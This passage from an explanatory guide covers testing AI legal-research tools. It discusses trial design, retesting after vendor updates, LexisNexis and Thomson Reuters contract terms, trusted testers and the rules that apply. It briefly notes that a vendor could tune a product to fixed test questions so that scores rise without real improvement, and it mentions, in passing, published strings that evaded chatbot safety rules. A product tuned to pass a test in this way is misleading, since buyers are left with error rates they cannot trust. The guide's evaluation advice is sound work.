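But the gain was uneven, and much of it came from fewer false alarms about sound cases. In 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for more than it was entitled to, students caught the problem 61% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, they caught the problem 73% of the time without it and 82% with it, a difference of one review. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

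The unaided group was also unusually careful. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four minutes. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled cases, although Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six of them. If the comparison group works under better conditions than the buyer's staff normally do, the trial may understate how many errors the tool prevents.

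A law firm could run a smaller version with 20 lawyers. Each lawyer does six assignments, three chosen at random to be done with the tool and three without. Reviewers grade the finished work without knowing whether the lawyer used the tool. The trial produces 60 pieces of work in each condition, enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 30% with 80% power, if results from the same lawyer are independent. If each assignment takes two hours to do and 40 minutes to grade, the trial takes 320 hours.

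The firm should also save what the tool wrote so that graders can measure how often the lawyers caught its errors and how often they rejected correct output. Williams considers these two rates central to using such tools well. If lawyers miss many errors, training or a better display of sources may help more than switching products.

### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to the version the buyer tested. Vendors can change the model, the search or the instructions, sometimes without announcing it. The law and the buyer's work also change.

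As an inexpensive precaution, the buyer can rerun a fixed set of 100 questions every quarter and after any announced update. If an update introduces a fault that affects 3% of answers, the buyer has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The buyer can also compare the old and new answers. If ten answers that were right are now wrong and only two that were wrong are now right, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04), and a full retest is justified.

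The rerun has to include the questions that the product got right. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of hallucinating on any question and fails 30 of 300. If the buyer repeats only those 30, about three will fail again, and the vendor will appear to have fixed 90% of the errors without having changed anything. If the buyer also repeats the 270 questions that passed, about 27 of them will now fail.

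By then, the vendor may have tuned the product to the fixed questions, so the buyer should add questions from the batch it held back and from recent work. If the product improves on the fixed questions but not on the new ones, tuning is a likely reason, although the new questions may be harder.

The answer key needs updating before each rerun, because a court may have overruled a case or a company may have restated its accounts. Graders should also regrade some old answers, undated and mixed in with the new ones, because a stricter grader could otherwise make an unchanged product look worse.

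## The access, contract terms and disclosures an outside test needs

A subscriber to Lexis or Westlaw can generally enter test questions by hand and grade the answers without asking the vendor. Automating the test or bringing in an outside evaluator requires the vendor's written permission, and publishing the results may too. None of the laws and professional rules described below requires a vendor to publish an error rate.

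### What got in the way of the 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and the company refused each time. It sold the tool to law firms but did not generally offer it for teaching or research. The researchers found start-up products such as Harvey and Vincent AI even harder to get.

LexisNexis also prohibited programmatic access, meaning queries sent by software instead of a person. That is one reason the test had only 202 questions. Putting 1,000 questions to two products, three times each, would take 6,000 submissions. At two minutes each, a person would need 200 hours to paste them in before any grading started.

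Lexis+ AI's responses changed during the study, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the underlying model had changed or LexisNexis had changed something around it. An unannounced update during a test can make the result meaningless. If a product hallucinates on 10% of questions before an update and 5% after it, and the update comes after question 120 of 300, the tester will measure about 7%, which is wrong for both versions.

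The vendor also receives every test question, so it can fix those answers without fixing what caused the errors. Magesh and colleagues compare this to what happened after other researchers published strings of text that got around chatbots' safety rules. OpenAI appeared to block the published strings, but one of those researchers reported that many others still worked.

Large firms can avoid some of these problems by testing privately. Paul Weiss, a law firm with over $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated Harvey internally but published no results, so smaller firms, which can least afford their own tests, learned nothing from it.

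### What LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters allow

The table compares LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 5 June, with Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) for American customers. Thomson Reuters' *Customer Contracting Hub* lists an update to the American terms on 1 September 2026, so a buyer should check each clause against the new text. Both companies also attach supplemental terms and individual order documents, which can add restrictions.

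| | LexisNexis, 2026 | Thomson Reuters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated queries | Banned without written permission, including queries by a customer's own AI agent | Automatic downloading and automatic connections to other software banned without written permission |
| Benchmarking | No clause | No clause, and customers may use trials only for their own evaluation |
| Competitive use | Banned | No specific ban |
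| Publishing results | No clause on test results, but customers may quote only "insubstantial portions" of the materials | No clause on test results, but a ban on publishing the company's "Property", defined broadly |
| Outside evaluators | No accounts for outside professional firms | No access for third parties |
| Product changes | Allowed without notice | Allowed, if the product's fundamental nature stays the same |

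The word "Property" could cause trouble for a law firm that plans to publish its test results. Thomson Reuters defines it to include "Usage Information", which includes "performance information" derived from a customer's use of the product. Read literally, that could cover an error rate that the firm measured itself. The company probably had its own usage statistics in mind, and a court might read the clause that way. But the firm should still get permission before publishing, particularly since neither side may use the other's name without consent.

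Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) for Canada had the same definition but were stricter in other ways. They banned customers from using the company's property to develop competing products, and let the company suspend a customer while it investigated a suspected breach. The company has since updated these terms as well.

The answers are easier to publish than the error rate. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) give the customer ownership of what the AI writes, except for any Thomson Reuters or licensed content in it. LexisNexis makes a similar exception. A firm might therefore own all the answers in its test but still need permission to publish the percentage that were wrong.

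LexisNexis' terms also limit the use of AI for grading. Customers may put its materials into an outside AI tool only for incidental use, and only if the tool keeps no data and the provider does not train on the materials. Repeated transfers as part of a set workflow can break this rule, even if done by hand. A firm that had a language model check 1,000 citations against text copied from Lexis would very likely break it. The firm could ask for permission, use human graders or get the court opinions elsewhere, though free collections have gaps.

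Customers also may not build a database of any materials or, in most cases, keep copyrighted materials for more than 90 days. A firm planning a retest next year should therefore save its questions, grades and citations, then look the sources up again for the retest.

Neither company lets the wider AI industry train on test questions, but neither promises to leave its own search or instructions unchanged after the product fails a question. LexisNexis promises not to train large language models on prompts and to treat them as carefully as confidential information. Thomson Reuters promises not to train generative models on them, but it may use prompts and answers to evaluate its product. A buyer's test question could therefore end up in Thomson Reuters' own test set, and engineers might tune the product until it answers correctly.

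Under the contracts, customers bear most of the losses from errors. LexisNexis provides its service "as is" and disclaims liability for errors. Thomson Reuters warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, and the only remedy is repair or replacement. Its customers also agree that they did not rely on any claim outside the contract. A law firm that bought CoCounsel because of the "95%+ accuracy" on a marketing page would therefore have trouble enforcing that number. A buyer who cares about an accuracy figure should get it written into the order, with a definition of accuracy and a test for it.

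### Financial data vendors

Financial vendors impose some of the same restrictions. CB Insights, which sells data on private companies, bans scraping, bots and developing a competing product in its *Master Subscription Agreement*. S&P Global's *GCP Products Terms of Use* allows only permitted users to use the content, for ordinary internal business. S&P Global counts reports and analysis that its products provide as its own content, so a subscriber may have less freedom to publish a tool's answers than a Thomson Reuters customer does.

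Those clauses limit automated testing and sharing, but they leave unclear whether a subscriber may benchmark a product internally or publish an error rate without quoting any content. A buyer should ask the vendor about both in writing. Kensho's *Website Terms of Use* go further and ban using the site for "competitive analysis", but they apply to the company's website and not necessarily to its products.

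A vendor's permission may not be enough. AlphaSense's *Third Party Data Vendor Terms* (2025) allow the outside companies that supply some of its content to enforce usage restrictions directly against AlphaSense's customers. A test that quotes brokers' research might therefore also need the broker's consent. Testing figures from company filings avoids most of this problem because the filings are public, as long as the graders get them from the SEC.

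### What to ask for

A buyer has the most leverage before signing. These are the most useful requests:

| Request | What it makes possible | What to do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A test account that allows automated queries and outside evaluators | Thousands of answers, and grading by people with no stake in the purchase | Have staff paste in fewer questions |
| A fixed version during the test, and notice of later changes | A rate that belongs to a known version | Finish within a week and rerun some questions regularly |
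| Logs of the passages the model received | Separating bad searches from misreadings | Compare the answer with the sources it lists |
| Permission to publish | Pooling results with other firms and letting outsiders check them | Keep the results internal |
| The vendor's test questions and grading rules | Regrading the vendor's own answers | Give the vendor's rate little weight |
| Results by type of question | Reweighting to the buyer's own work | Run a separate test |

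Notice of changes also matters because a customer's right to end the contract can expire. A LexisNexis customer may end its agreement if a change materially degrades its access to a service it regularly uses, but it must give notice within 90 days of the change. A firm that tests once a quarter could find the problem just after the deadline. It's also doubtful whether a higher error rate counts as degraded "access", so a buyer might ask for a right to end the contract if the error rate on an agreed test rises above a set level.

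With logs, Magesh and colleagues could have determined much of what they had to guess. If the logs show that the model received the right passage and still answered wrongly, the vendor needs a better model or better instructions. If the passage never reached the model, the vendor needs a better search. A vendor may object that rivals could use complete logs to learn how its search works. It could supply logs only for the wrong answers, and only to graders who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

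Permission to publish should cover the product's name, the counts, the questions and short quotations from the answers. The vendor can reasonably ask to see the results two weeks early and correct mistakes in the grading. It shouldn't be able to veto publication, because vendors would tend to block bad results.

The grading rules may matter more than the questions. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer in June 2024 that its tests looked at the "overall helpfulness" of answers and the potential harm of inaccuracies. It also scored how comprehensive and relevant the answers were. Without the grading rules, outsiders can't tell how much these judgments affected its figure of about 90% accuracy.

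A vendor that has kept the records can report results by question type with little effort, and a firm could reweight those results to match its own mix of requests without running a test.

Magesh and colleagues also want vendors to disclose the mix of questions customers ask. That would help, but that mix depends partly on the vendor's claims. Lawyers who believe a tool is reliable may give it harder work, which could raise its error rate in use even if the product hasn't changed.

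### Why vendors refuse, and how a trusted tester could help

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have given few public reasons for refusing particular tests. Their contracts and those of the financial vendors suggest three concerns: they license some content from others, they have to protect confidential information, and they don't want rivals to use their products to build better ones. These concerns are legitimate, but none requires keeping error rates secret.

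One solution is a tester that both vendors and buyers trust. It could work like this:

1. The tester writes the questions from public or invented facts, so that they contain no client information, and shows them to no vendor.
2. Each vendor supplies an account with the same product that customers get, and agrees not to store the questions or answers.
3. The tester reads licensed sources on the vendor's own platform and publishes only counts and short quotations.
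4. Rivals see the published results but not the logs.
5. After each round, the tester gives vendors their errors, retires those questions and writes new ones.

Magesh and colleagues point to face recognition as a model, where the standards agency NIST tests companies' software itself. By contrast, vendors' own audits of face recognition and hiring software missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

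Legal research tools are harder to test in isolation than face recognition software. NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers with images the developers have never seen, but a legal research tool needs its vendor's huge, constantly updated database. The test questions therefore have to pass through the vendor's systems, and the tester has to trust the vendor's promise not to store them. LexisNexis already requires this kind of promise from the makers of AI tools that handle its materials, so a buyer could fairly ask for the same in return.

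A trusted tester needs funding from someone who gains no influence over the results. Fees from many law firms would probably be better than fees from the vendors. Even then, a vendor that expects a bad score has a reason not to take part, unless enough buyers refuse to sign contracts for untested tools.

### The consortium proposed in 2024

The two largest vendors once seemed willing to set up something similar. After the dispute over the 2024 study, Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that it was in early discussions about a consortium to develop and maintain shared benchmarks for a range of legal work. It said it was talking to legal technology companies, law firms and academic researchers, including Stanford. LexisNexis told the site that it was happy to work on benchmarks with others, including Thomson Reuters.

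That was a promising start, since a test run jointly with the study's researchers would have been hard for either side to dismiss. But the tests that followed were run separately. Vals AI published its 2025 comparison without either company, and some vendors that had opted in to the research part later withdrew, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters later built CoCoBench, which it controls.

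Thomson Reuters could still make CoCoBench useful to outsiders by letting a bar association or a group of law librarians hold back some of the tasks, run competing products on them and publish the rates. That would give buyers much of what the consortium promised.

### What the law and professional rules require

In the United States, the duty to check falls mainly on the lawyer. Most states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including "thoroughness and preparation", and Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to make sure non-lawyers' work meets the lawyer's obligations. Bar bodies in New York and California have told lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of the technology they use.

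Magesh and colleagues argue that this leaves lawyers to choose between checking every statement and citation, which uses up much of the time the tool saves, and relying on a product whose risks they don't know. A buyer's own test can show where closer checking is necessary, but it can't justify dropping review altogether. Under Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026), customers may not use AI output to help give legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed it first.

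The main limits on vendors concern advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis before making a factual claim. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the accuracy on general text was 53%. By the same standard, a legal vendor that advertises "95%+ accuracy" should have evidence for the number, but it doesn't have to publish it.

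Section 43(a) of the federal Lanham Act lets companies sue over misleading advertising that harms their business. Magesh and colleagues write that customers can sue too. That appears to be wrong, because the Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the Act does not protect a business that a supplier misled into buying an inferior product. LexisNexis could therefore sue Thomson Reuters over a false accuracy claim that cost it sales, but a law firm misled by the claim would have to rely on its contract or on state law.

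The SEC also charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI, and in 2024 they paid a combined $400,000 to settle. The cases did not set a standard for how accurate a research tool must be.

Bank supervisors have come closest to asking for test results. In 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate models they buy as well as ones they build, and to expect vendors to supply test results showing that a product works. In 2023 the federal banking agencies added guidance on outside suppliers, which covers checks before signing, contract terms and later monitoring. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank needs to confirm which version applies and whether it covers generative AI.

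This guidance is for banks, so it does not cover many investment firms that use AI research tools. It also concerns what a vendor shows its customer privately. A bank could cite it when asking AlphaSense or Bloomberg for error rates by type of question, but the vendor could answer under a confidentiality agreement, in which case other buyers would not see the figures.
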